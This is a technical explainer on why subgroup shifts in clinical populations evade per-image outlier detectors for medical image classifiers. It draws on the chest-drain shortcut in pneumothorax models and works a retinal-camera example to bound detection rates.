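# Why subgroup shifts evade outlier detection in medical imaging

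## What validation promises and what an outlier detector checks

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a probability for each of several diagnoses. Before it enters clinical use, its developers measure how often it is right on images from a broad collection of patients. The hospital that later uses it may have a different mix, such as more elderly people or images from only one of the cameras in the original collection, and this change is called a subgroup shift. The classifier may no longer perform as measured, even though every image at the hospital resembles images the developers already had. The usual technical safeguard against unfamiliar images is an outlier detector, software that scores each incoming image and flags the strange ones. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*,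 showed by experiment that subgroup shifts can escape it.

### From training to a performance figure

Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the usual way to build one. Developers collect images with known diagnoses and split them into three sets. An algorithm adjusts the weights on the training set until the network's predictions match the diagnoses. Developers monitor progress on a second, smaller set so that they can stop before the network memorises its training images. They use the test set only at the end, to measure how the finished network performs on images not used to build it.

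Engineers call the monitoring set the "validation set", but regulators use "validation" to mean something else. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, reserves the word for objective evidence that a finished device meets the requirements of its intended use. The regulatory meaning is the one that matters for subgroup shift, because the performance figures that hospitals rely on come from this kind of validation.

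Two of those figures, sensitivity and specificity, come from diagnostic medicine. Sensitivity is the probability that a person with the disease gets a positive result, and specificity is the probability that a person without it gets a negative one. Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right. Because the classifier returns a probability, somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a result counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a particular cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease receives a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it.

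Koch and colleagues explain that to call a medical system "safe" is to judge that its benefits outweigh the harm from its errors, and that this judgement is based on the error rates found in validation. If the classifier errs more often in practice, the accumulated harm may exceed what anyone agreed to accept.

Each figure is an average over one particular set of patients. Overall sensitivity is the average of the subgroup sensitivities, weighted by each subgroup's share of the diseased patients. A classifier that performs evenly across subgroups can therefore have the same overall sensitivity as one that performs very well for most patients and poorly for a few. The FDA guidance warns that acceptable results in some subgroups may mask worse results in others when the evaluation covers only the total population.

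None of this is specific to neural networks, and physicians have discussed it since 1978. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) review what is known in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. A test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients tested, although many clinicians think of them as fixed. A test most often misclassifies people whose true condition lies near the diagnostic cut-off, so it performs worse in a population full of borderline cases than in one made up of the plainly ill and the plainly healthy. In one of their examples, a positive exercise test multiplied the odds of coronary artery disease by 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but only by 3.8 in patients with higher pressure.

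Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the same hospital's orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% each. Another evaluates the same test in the general population and reports 72% and 92%. These results can differ without either study containing a mistake. In a family practice where one in ten patients with symptoms has a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection by the hospital study's figures, but a 50% chance by the general-population figures.

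The obvious remedy, which the FDA guidance recommends, is to report performance for each subgroup separately. This works when the attribute that defines the subgroup has been recorded, as sex and hospital often are. But many attributes that affect performance are ones nobody has measured or thought of. A subgroup defined by one of these is a hidden subgroup, and the reported results won't show performance on it separately.

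### Two populations and the support they share

P is the validation population, the mix of patients and images on which developers measured performance, and Q is the deployment population, the mix the classifier is used on in practice. Research papers usually call P the source distribution and Q the target distribution. Each is a probability distribution, which specifies how likely every possible image is to appear. The support of a distribution is the set of images that can appear, however rarely.

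Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, define a subgroup shift by two conditions:

support(Q) ⊆ support(P) and P ≠ Q

Anything that can appear in deployment could also have appeared in validation, but the frequencies differ. In the simplest case the validation population consists of one subgroup, whose images follow a distribution G, and the remaining patients, whose images follow a distribution R. If the subgroup's share of the validation population is π, then

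P = πG + (1 − π)R

and a subgroup shift changes the share while G and R stay as they were. At the extreme, a hospital treats nobody outside the subgroup, and Q = G.

In an everyday case, developers validate a classifier on adults of all ages, and a clinic then uses it mainly for elderly patients. The validation data included elderly patients, so each new image is of a familiar kind. An out-of-distribution (OOD) shift instead breaks the condition on support, because the new images are of a kind that P does not contain. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a typical example from dermatology in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions without pen marks, then presented photographs of skin that a clinician had marked in ink.

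Whether ink is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends entirely on P. If a tenth of the validation photographs had carried ink, the same images from a clinic that marks every lesion would be a subgroup shift. Diverse validation data are good practice, and the FDA guidance suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. But every site that developers add enlarges the support of P, so more of the populations that the classifier could later meet fall inside it, and shifts that would have been OOD become subgroup shifts. The extra data may well improve the classifier, but they also make a change of population harder to notice.

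The edge of the support is also hard to define in practice. Anthony and colleagues point out that an absolute boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images would presuppose a perfect detector, so they use a working rule to set the boundary for each dataset. A kind of image that makes up one in ten thousand of the validation population is technically within the support, but for most practical purposes it might as well be outside.

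### What changes: disease, images or equipment

A different vocabulary sorts shifts by their content. Let X stand for the image, Y for the diagnosis and Pr for probability.

- **Prevalence shift** is a change in how common the disease is, Pr(Y), while the images of diseased patients and of healthy patients look as they did before, so that Pr(X | Y) stays the same.
- **Covariate shift** is a change in which images arrive, Pr(X), while the probability of disease given a particular image, Pr(Y | X), stays the same.
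- **Acquisition shift** is a change in how the equipment renders the same anatomy, for instance through another scanner, resolution or imaging protocol.

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, illustrate prevalence shift with a classifier trained when a disease was rare and used during an outbreak. Their example of covariate shift is a classifier trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count both acquisition shift and changes in the make-up of the patient population as forms of covariate shift.

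Each of these labels can apply to either a subgroup shift or an OOD shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model whose developers used a high-resolution 3-tesla magnetic resonance scanner and mostly younger patients. Hospitals then run the model on scans from conventional 1.5-tesla machines, and their patients have a different age distribution. The scanner change is an acquisition shift, and it is OOD because the development data contain no 1.5-tesla scans. The age change is closer to a subgroup shift, since "mostly younger" leaves some older patients in the data. If the developers had included a few hundred 1.5-tesla scans, the scanner change would have been a subgroup shift too.

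Under covariate shift, the link between image and diagnosis stays the same across populations, and so does the ideal prediction rule. Castro and colleagues note that a predictor learned in one population can then carry over directly to another, provided the model is not too simple for the task and the training data cover the support of the new population. A subgroup shift may satisfy the condition on coverage and still lower the measured performance. A real network only approximates the ideal rule, and the approximation tends to be worse where training images were few. Even the ideal rule errs more often on intrinsically ambiguous images, so a hospital with more of them will see more errors from an unchanged classifier.

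### One image, one score, one threshold

An outlier detector reduces each image to a single number, its score. Conventions differ, but suppose that a high score means an ordinary image. The people who set up the detector run it on validation images and set a threshold so that 95% of the images score above it. In use, the detector flags any image that scores below the threshold. The decision depends only on that image and the fixed threshold, not on the images that arrived earlier.

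To catch unusual images, the detector also flags 5% of ordinary ones. A clinic that takes 200 images a day should expect about ten flags a day even when nothing has shifted.

Detectors differ in how they compute the score. Anthony and colleagues compared 40 methods, and most of those in use belong to one of three families. Confidence-based detectors treat an image as suspect if the largest of the classifier's predicted probabilities is low. Feature-based detectors use the list of numbers, called features, that a network computes from an image on the way to a diagnosis. They measure how far the new image's features lie from those of the training images. Many use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the training features spread in each direction.

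The remaining detectors work on the image itself, without the classifier. Density-based detectors estimate how probable the image is under P. Reconstruction-based detectors, which are closely related, use a network trained to reproduce ordinary images, and treat a large difference between the original and the reproduction as a sign that the image is unusual. This assumes that the network reproduces unfamiliar images badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that this assumption often fails in medical imaging, where the network may reproduce an abnormal image quite faithfully.

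All of these scores are proxies for the property of interest, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the mismatch is fundamental. Low confidence means that the classifier's output is split between the diagnoses it was trained to distinguish, which also happens with ordinary but ambiguous images. Confidence can also be high on an unfamiliar kind of image. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares the features it uses to tell trucks from cars, since it was not trained to recognise dogs. Distance in feature space has the same problem, because a new kind of image will not lie far from the training images if the network never learned a feature that distinguishes it.

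To judge a detector, researchers give it a mix of validation and shifted images and measure how well its scores separate the two. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen validation image gets a more ordinary score than a randomly chosen shifted image. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means none, and anything below 0.5 means the shifted images generally look more ordinary than the validation images.

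AUC covers all possible thresholds, but a hospital uses only one, so the detection rate at 95% acceptance is the more practical measure. It is the share of shifted images that the detector flags when the threshold is set so that 95% of validation images pass. Many papers treat in-distribution images as the positive class and therefore report the complement, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". A false positive rate of 20% in that convention is a detection rate of 80%. The baseline is a detection rate of 5%, which a detector would get by flagging 5% of images at random.

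Even a flawless outlier detector would miss a subgroup shift. If it could always determine whether an image lay within the support of P, it would correctly pass every image. The shift changes only how often different kinds of images appear, which is not a property of any individual image.

Real detectors may flag some subgroups more often than others. If a detector flags 9% of one subgroup's images against 5% overall, a hospital that treats only that subgroup will see nearly twice the overall flag rate. No individual flag would reveal this. Someone would have to count flags over several weeks and compare the rate with the validation figure, which means comparing groups of images.

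### Comparing groups

If a classifier's validation data includes patients aged 20 to 90, two hundred consecutive patients over 75 are unusual as a group, even though a single 78-year-old is not. A two-sample test quantifies how much such a group differs from the validation data.

The procedure starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the two groups come from the same distribution, P = Q. The analyst draws one set of cases from the validation data and another from deployment, then computes a test statistic, a number that tends to grow as the sets become less alike. For age, it could be the difference between the two means. Because random samples from one population differ by chance, the analyst also works out how large the statistic would typically be under the null hypothesis. If chance alone would produce a value at least as large as the observed one in at most 5% of comparisons,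 the test rejects the null hypothesis and reports a shift.

That 5% is the test's false alarm rate. Its power, or detection rate, is the probability that it reports a shift when one exists. Koch and colleagues estimate both by drawing many pairs of samples, running the test on each pair, and counting how often it reports a shift. The fraction of pairs with a reported shift estimates the power when the two samples come from different populations, and the false alarm rate when both come from P. Power rises with the number of images in each sample and with the size of the shift. A negative result may therefore mean that the test had too few images, so it is weak evidence that P and Q are the same.

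A 5% false alarm rate applies to each image for an outlier detector, but to each comparison for a group test. A clinic that runs an outlier detector on 200 images a day would expect ten false alarms a day, while one that runs a group test once a week would expect two or three a year.

Images are harder to compare than ages because each contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, few of which mean anything alone. Tests for images therefore use a network to reduce each image to a manageable set of numbers, then compare those. Koch and colleagues stress that the comparison itself needs no diagnoses for the deployment images. This matters in practice because the most direct check, measuring the classifier's accuracy again at the new hospital, requires a confirmed diagnosis for every patient in the sample.

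A group test is delayed because it must first collect enough images. A clinic that takes 50 images a day and needs 500 for a comparison gets its first result after ten working days, and by then the classifier has already processed all 500.

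## Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs: how a subgroup hides inside a validation set

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air escape. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and it shows that doctors have already found the collapsed lung and begun to treat it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) showed that patients with drains made up most of the positive cases in a widely used test set, and that a classifier did much better on them than on patients without drains. The paper calls the presence of such subgroups in a dataset "hidden stratification", which affects both what a classifier learns and how well it appears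 to perform.

### An audit of a pneumothorax classifier

The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released in 2017. It contains 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients, and software extracted the labels for 14 conditions from radiologists' reports. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) points out that all the images come from a single specialist hospital, and that 84% of them belong to patients with more than one image. Patients with a drain often have repeat X-rays to check on it, which probably made drains more common in the data.

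The classifier was a public copy of CheXNet, a network that Stanford researchers had introduced in 2017. A radiologist looked through its false positives and false negatives, a procedure called error auditing, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The dataset doesn't record drains, so the radiologist labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had one. Eighty percent of these cases did.

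| Measure | All pneumothorax cases | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | not reported | 0.90 | 0.60 |

At a cut-off that correctly cleared half of the people without a pneumothorax, the classifier missed 1% of pneumothorax cases with a drain and 15% of those without one. The patients without a drain most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judge that patients with a drain face almost no further risk from the condition.

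The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If both subgroup AUCs use the same negative images, the overall AUC must be their average, weighted by each subgroup's share of the positive cases. With drains in 80% of positive cases, that average would be 0.91, but the published overall AUC is 0.87. A share of about 60% would fit better, and Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, counted drains in 1,692 of 2,665 positive test images, or 63%. The 80% and 63% figures may cover different images, but both mean that most positive cases came from patients already under treatment.

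### Shortcut or easier cases?

Training strengthens a network's response to any feature that predicts the label, even one a doctor wouldn't accept as evidence. A drain predicts pneumothorax well, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may arise because small untreated pneumothoraces are so subtle that radiologists often miss them too.

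Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, could separate the two explanations because they had recorded the size of each pneumothorax. They used 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital, all of patients lying on their backs. Drains appeared in 74.9% of the cases with one collapsed lung and in 12.7% of the controls. Small pneumothoraces made up about 40% of cases both with and without a drain. Even so, an algorithm they had trained on ChestX-ray14 reached an AUC of 0.767 on cases with a drain and only 0.601 on cases without. The algorithm could not distinguish pneumothoraces without a drain from healthy lungs with a drain. Size cannot account for that, so the algorithm must have been responding to the drain.

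The 2020 result describes a 2017 design, and developers have since found ways to narrow the gap. Rueckel and colleagues trained a later version of their algorithm on images in which annotators had outlined the pneumothorax itself. That version's AUC was 0.892 with a drain and 0.831 without. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial classifier on 2,557 chest X-ray studies and found it no worse in any of the subgroups they examined, including those defined by drains. This was the vendor's own study, although Oakden-Rayner was one of its authors.

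The problem persists in newer designs. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on pairs of images and text. Five detected pneumothorax better when a drain was present, and the sixth detected it no better than chance. Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from the image network of one of the six, and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They split the negative images by drain as well as the positive ones, so their smaller gap is not directly comparable with the one from 2020.

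### The same classifier in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital installs the 2017 classifier in its emergency department, a natural place for it. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) presents another classifier, designed to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue at night, when a radiologist may not see them for some time. Emergency doctors order the X-ray to find out whether a lung has collapsed and to choose a treatment, so almost no patient has a drain yet.

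Chest X-rays can be sorted by pneumothorax and drain into four kinds: collapsed lung with a drain, collapsed lung without one, no collapse but a drain, and neither. Almost all X-rays from the emergency department are of the two kinds without drains. The NIH test set has plenty of both. Pedersen and colleagues count 973 images of collapsed lungs without a drain and 12,437 images with neither, although the second number relies on automatic labels that miss some drains. Each emergency X-ray therefore matches a kind that the developers had in validation, and chests without drains are, if anything, more typical than chests with them, so there is no basis for an outlier detector to flag it.

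The only unusual thing is that so many images in a row lack a drain. If just a tenth of the validation images showed a drain, a random sample of 100 would include none about once in 38,000 draws. The emergency department produces 100 images in a row without a drain every few days.

The reported AUC of 0.87 no longer applies, because it came mostly from patients whom this department doesn't see. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) showed in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* how much a change in the mix of patients alone can change the AUC. They trained a pneumothorax classifier on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and built three test sets with 300 positive and 300 negative images each. The AUC was 0.85 when every positive image showed a drain, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images, which came from a hospital the classifier had not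 trained on, the corresponding figures were 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66.

An AUC of 0.77 is a better guide than 0.87 to how the 2017 classifier would perform in the emergency department, but it isn't a forecast, because the negative images would also differ. Some patients without a pneumothorax in the validation data had drains, and the drains probably caused false alarms that wouldn't occur in the emergency department. Rueckel and colleagues found that AUC generally rose as drains became rarer among the negatives. The department may also see smaller pneumothoraces, or more patients who can stand for the X-ray, so only a test on its own patients would give the true figure.

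The usual approval process might not reveal this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the test images reflected the hospital's pneumothorax patients, so a regulator could approve the classifier based on an accurate overall result. They argue that regulators should require careful testing for hidden stratification before approval.

### How a clinic comes to resemble a subgroup

An emergency department sees patients at a different stage from those in the validation population. Other clinics have a similar mismatch for other reasons, and none of these mismatches requires an unfamiliar kind of image.

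Geography is the simplest cause of subgroup shift, because a hospital treats the people who live near it. Classifiers often perform differently between patient groups, in retinal screening as well as in chest X-rays. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2026) tested a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on 22,281 images from CheXpert, 5% of them from Black patients. For Black patients, the classifier's sensitivity was 0.60, compared with 0.47 overall, and its specificity was 0.89, compared with 0.94. In a hospital in a mostly Black district, the classifier would detect a larger share of enlarged hearts than it did in validation, but it would also raise more false alarms.

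Referral can produce opposite subgroups within one hospital. Patients reach a thoracic surgery ward after another doctor has diagnosed them, so nearly every patient with a pneumothorax there may have a drain, while almost none in the emergency department do. A hospital can also create a subgroup by choosing when to run the classifier, for instance only at night.

Equipment can affect a classifier's performance even when the validation data covered every type in use. Patients who can stand usually have an X-ray taken from back to front. Those confined to bed are X-rayed from front to back with a mobile machine, which makes the heart look larger. In the same cardiomegaly study, sensitivity was 0.59 for back-to-front images and 0.46 for front-to-back ones, so an intensive care unit with only mobile machines would get the lower sensitivity. Age often changes along with equipment, since a ward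 for elderly patients has more people who cannot stand. The classifier was right on 91% of images from patients under 60 but only 84% from older ones.

The stage and severity of disease affect many diagnoses besides pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a hip-fracture classifier with a sensitivity of 98.1% detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the total. Subtle fractures would make up a far larger share at a clinic that mainly sees patients whose fractures were not obvious at first.

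### Counting recorded attributes and reweighting

Hospitals already record age, sex, department and machine for most images. An obvious remedy is to compare how common each value is in deployment and in validation, then recalculate the expected performance for the new mix. For accuracy the calculation is a weighted average:

expected accuracy = sum over subgroups of (share in deployment × accuracy in validation)

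In the cardiomegaly study, 45% of the images came from patients under 60, for whom accuracy was 0.91, and 55% came from older patients, for whom it was 0.84. The weighted average, 0.45 × 0.91 + 0.55 × 0.84, gives the reported overall accuracy of 0.87. A clinic where 90% of patients are over 60 should expect 0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.84, or about 0.85. The clinic can make this estimate without confirming any diagnoses. Sensitivity is harder to recalculate because it is weighted by each age group's share of the diseased patients, which the clinic doesn't know until it has diagnoses.

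The calculation works if validation and deployment records both contain the attribute, each subgroup has enough validation images for a reliable estimate, and performance within each subgroup stays the same. The drain experiment by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues meets these conditions. The average of 0.85 and 0.77 is 0.81, the AUC they measured on the evenly mixed test set. If the NIH data had recorded drains, the emergency department could have set the drain share to zero and used 0.77 as a first estimate.

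Without drain labels, the remedy fails without warning. Suppose the emergency department's patients have the same ages and the same proportion of men as the validation population. Every monitored frequency then matches, and reweighting by age and sex returns the original 0.87. But in every age and sex group, most patients with a pneumothorax had a drain in the validation population, and almost none do in the emergency department. Reweighting assumes that performance within each recorded group stays the same, but here it changes because so few patients have drains.

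A recorded attribute can sometimes stand in for a missing one. For example, a hospital that saw a sudden rise in images from the emergency department would at least know that its mix of patients had changed. But reweighting by department would require validation results from emergency patients, and developers seldom publish subgroup results. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups, fewer than 4% gave information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors.

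Developers can also add an attribute later, once somebody knows that it matters. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, 2023) describes hand-made labels for drains and other tubes, covering 3,709 of the NIH pneumothorax images. Labelling by hand is slow, but automatic labels are less dependable. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images that stood out in their analysis, they found drains in three that software had labelled as having none.

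Developers also cannot solve the problem by recording every attribute, because ten attributes with two values each define 1,024 combinations, and most of these would contain too few diseased patients to measure sensitivity.

### Searching for subgroups automatically

If the important attribute is unknown, software can group images with similar features and measure the classifier's performance in each group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version of this on the pneumothorax images, using k-means clustering. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in the cluster with few, so a person looking through the clusters could have discovered the drain problem. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

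*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate method, adapted from an algorithm called DOMINO. It takes each image's features from a separate network, trained on general photographs and captions, and combines them with the medical classifier's predicted probabilities. A statistical model then divides the images into 15 groups. Grouping the images doesn't require their diagnoses, although measuring each group's accuracy does.

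To test the method on a case with a known answer, they added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common on images of diseased patients. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing images with and without lines missed most of the performance gap, but the groups that the method found automatically recovered it without any information about either mark.

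On unaltered chest X-rays, the method repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups reached about 90%. Dividing the same images by recorded attributes exposed no group that weak. The groups the method found did not correspond well to sex, age or ethnicity, so the usual subgroup report would have missed them. On photographs of skin lesions, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with 5% accuracy, so the classifier must have labelled at least 684 of the benign lesions malignant.

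The 2026 study by the same group examined the cardiomegaly classifier in more detail. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 automatic groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, compared with 0.39 to 0.60. The wider ranges for the automatic groups probably overstate the danger, because the method sorts images partly by the classifier's own predictions. The group with the lowest accuracy consists almost entirely of images that the classifier called positive. Its accuracy of 0.61 is roughly how often the classifier's positive results are right across the whole test set, so the group may reflect the classifier's general error rate more than a distinct type of patient.

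Other groups are more informative. Bissoto and colleagues noticed that one weak group contained many patients with pacemakers. They retrained the classifier to do better on that group, using only the automatic group labels. Other researchers had recorded which of 200 test images showed a pacemaker. On the images that did, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. But Bissoto and colleagues could not explain every group. Two had similar recorded attributes but sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15. In such cases, they recommend that a specialist look for a feature the images share, and that the hospital meanwhile refer patients in weak groups for manual assessment.

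*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that groups images by attributes people can name, such as age band, camera or image quality. CAPRA trains networks to estimate these attributes from the image itself, corrects the estimates using a small set of images with recorded attributes, then groups all the other images by the corrected values. On retinal photographs, the groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to failure, which was age, for 83.3% of images, compared with 37.6% for clusters based on image features alone. On chest X-rays, CAPRA did slightly worse than the image clusters, with 70.5% agreement against 72.2%, and a method that clusters maps of the image regions behind each prediction reached 84.2%.

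Li and colleagues also passed CAPRA's groups to five existing training methods on three datasets. Accuracy in the worst group improved in 14 of the 15 combinations, and balanced accuracy over all patients improved in 11. On retinal photographs, recording the attributes for only 2% to 5% of the images gave most of the benefit, so the method is useful to a hospital whose records are incomplete. However, it would have revealed the pneumothorax problem only if somebody had already included chest drains in the list of attributes.

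## A worked example: one camera type supplies 40% of validation images and all deployment images

Several figures in the chest drain case are uncertain, including the subgroup's share of the test images. This section uses an invented example with exact figures to calculate how many deployment images an outlier detector could flag at best, and how far performance could fall. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) describes the kind of situation this example represents, in which developers validate an eye-screening algorithm on images from many sites and devices, but the hospitals that then use it most have poorer imaging.

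### An invented retinal screening tool

Suppose a company develops a tool that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. In the validation population, 60% of images come from table-mounted cameras and 40% from handheld ones, and the disease is equally common in both groups of patients. The tool's sensitivity is 0.90 on table-camera images and 0.75 on handheld images, so its overall sensitivity is

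0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.84

The company reports a sensitivity of 0.84, which is correct for the validation population. A mobile screening programme then adopts the tool and uses only handheld cameras. If 1,000 of its patients have the disease, the tool would miss 160 of them at the reported sensitivity, but with handheld cameras it will miss about 250.

The programme uses only handheld cameras, so Q is the distribution of handheld images. With R for table-camera images and π for the handheld share, the formula for the validation population becomes

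P = πQ + (1 − π)R, with π = 0.40

### At most one image in eight

The programme also runs an outlier detector, with a threshold at which it flags a share α = 5% of validation images. Write f(Q) for the share of handheld images it flags and f(R) for the share of table-camera images. The overall share is the weighted average of the two:

α = π f(Q) + (1 − π) f(R)

Since f(R) cannot be negative, π f(Q) cannot be larger than α, and therefore

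f(Q) ≤ α/π = 0.05/0.40 = 0.125

Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 validation images, 400 are handheld, and the detector flags 50 images in total. Even if all 50 are handheld, the detector flags only 12.5% of the handheld images. The programme's images follow the same distribution as those 400, so on average at least 87.5% of them will pass.

Most detectors would not reach the limit. A detector whose scores don't depend on the camera would flag 5% of the programme's images, the same share as in validation. One that gives table-camera images higher outlier scores could flag none. In the emergency department example, if nine tenths of the validation images showed no drain, the limit would be 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%, barely above the ordinary false alarm rate.

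The derivation doesn't depend on how the detector works, so a larger network or a better score cannot change the result. It holds even for a detector that could calculate the exact probability of every image under P. It also holds if the detector's makers knew in advance that the programme would use handheld cameras, as long as the detector flags only 5% of validation images.

Even perfect knowledge of P doesn't determine which 5% of images to flag. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many sets of images each hold 95% of a distribution, and a detector must treat one of them as ordinary. Detectors usually use the set with the highest probability density, but density depends on the numerical format of the image. A reversible change of format loses no information, yet it can squeeze some images closer together and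 spread others apart, which changes their densities and can even reverse which images have higher density. Two detectors that both know P perfectly but use different formats could therefore disagree, with one flagging many handheld images and the other hardly any.

### Why a different threshold does not help

The programme could change the threshold so that the detector flags more images. At α = 20%, the detector could flag at most 0.20/0.40 = 50% of handheld images. But it would then also flag 20% of the images at a clinic with the same mix of cameras as in validation, or 40 a day if the clinic takes 200. To flag every handheld image, the detector must flag at least 40% of the validation population. At any threshold, it flags handheld images at no more than 1/π = 2.5 times the overall validation rate.

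AUC covers all thresholds at once, and it has a limit too. Draw one image at random from validation and one from the programme. With probability 0.60 the validation image comes from a table camera, and an ideal detector will rank it as the more ordinary of the two. With probability 0.40 both images come from handheld cameras. They then follow the same distribution, so any ranking is right half the time. The highest possible AUC is

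0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80

or 1 − π/2 in general. An AUC of 0.80 would look respectable in a table of results, although the detector that achieved it could still pass seven of every eight programme images at the 5% setting.

### Impossibility theorems for overlapping distributions

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, showed that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. *GradPCA* (2025) proves a version of this result for a single detector. For any detector and P, there is another distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing, because one can build that distribution from images the detector tends to pass. In both results, an adversary can choose the distribution after seeing the detector, but the α/π limit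 applies even when the detector's makers know Q first and design for it.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied an algorithm that trains only on in-distribution images and is tested on a mixture of in-distribution and OOD images in an unknown proportion. They call OOD detection learnable if, for every pair of distributions considered, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows. They proved that it is not learnable when the two distributions overlap, provided the available detectors include ones that make no errors on either distribution alone.

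Suppose a stream mixes images from the validation population with images from the programme, and a detector must flag those from the programme. No detector can do this without error, because a handheld image could have come from either source. If half the stream comes from the programme, the best rule is to flag every handheld image. This catches all the programme images but also flags 40% of the validation images, for an overall error rate of 20%. If less than about 29% of the stream comes from the programme, flagging nothing produces fewer errors. An algorithm trained only on validation images has no way to learn which of these situations it will face.

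In the theorem, OOD images belong to classes missing from the training data, such as a disease the classifier wasn't trained on. A subgroup shift adds no new class, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. But its proof relies on the overlap between the two distributions, which is complete in a subgroup shift.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, adds corresponding results for AUC. These are harder to achieve because different shifts call for different rankings. A detector that ranks all handheld images as less ordinary than table-camera images reaches the maximum AUC of 0.80 for the programme. If a second clinic uses only table cameras, the same detector gets an AUC of 0.30 there, while the reverse ranking would get 0.70. The company cannot choose the better ranking without knowing which clinic will buy the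 tool.

Whether detection is "not learnable" depends on the definition. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) agree that error-free detection is impossible when the distributions overlap. But their definition gives the algorithm the proportion of OOD images in advance and only requires it to approach the best achievable error, so detection can be learnable despite an overlap. For the evenly mixed stream of retinal images, the best achievable error is still 20%. They also show that a lack of overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable. A minimum distance between the two kinds of image is sufficient, but a subgroup shift by definition cannot have one.

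### Why ten images reveal what one cannot

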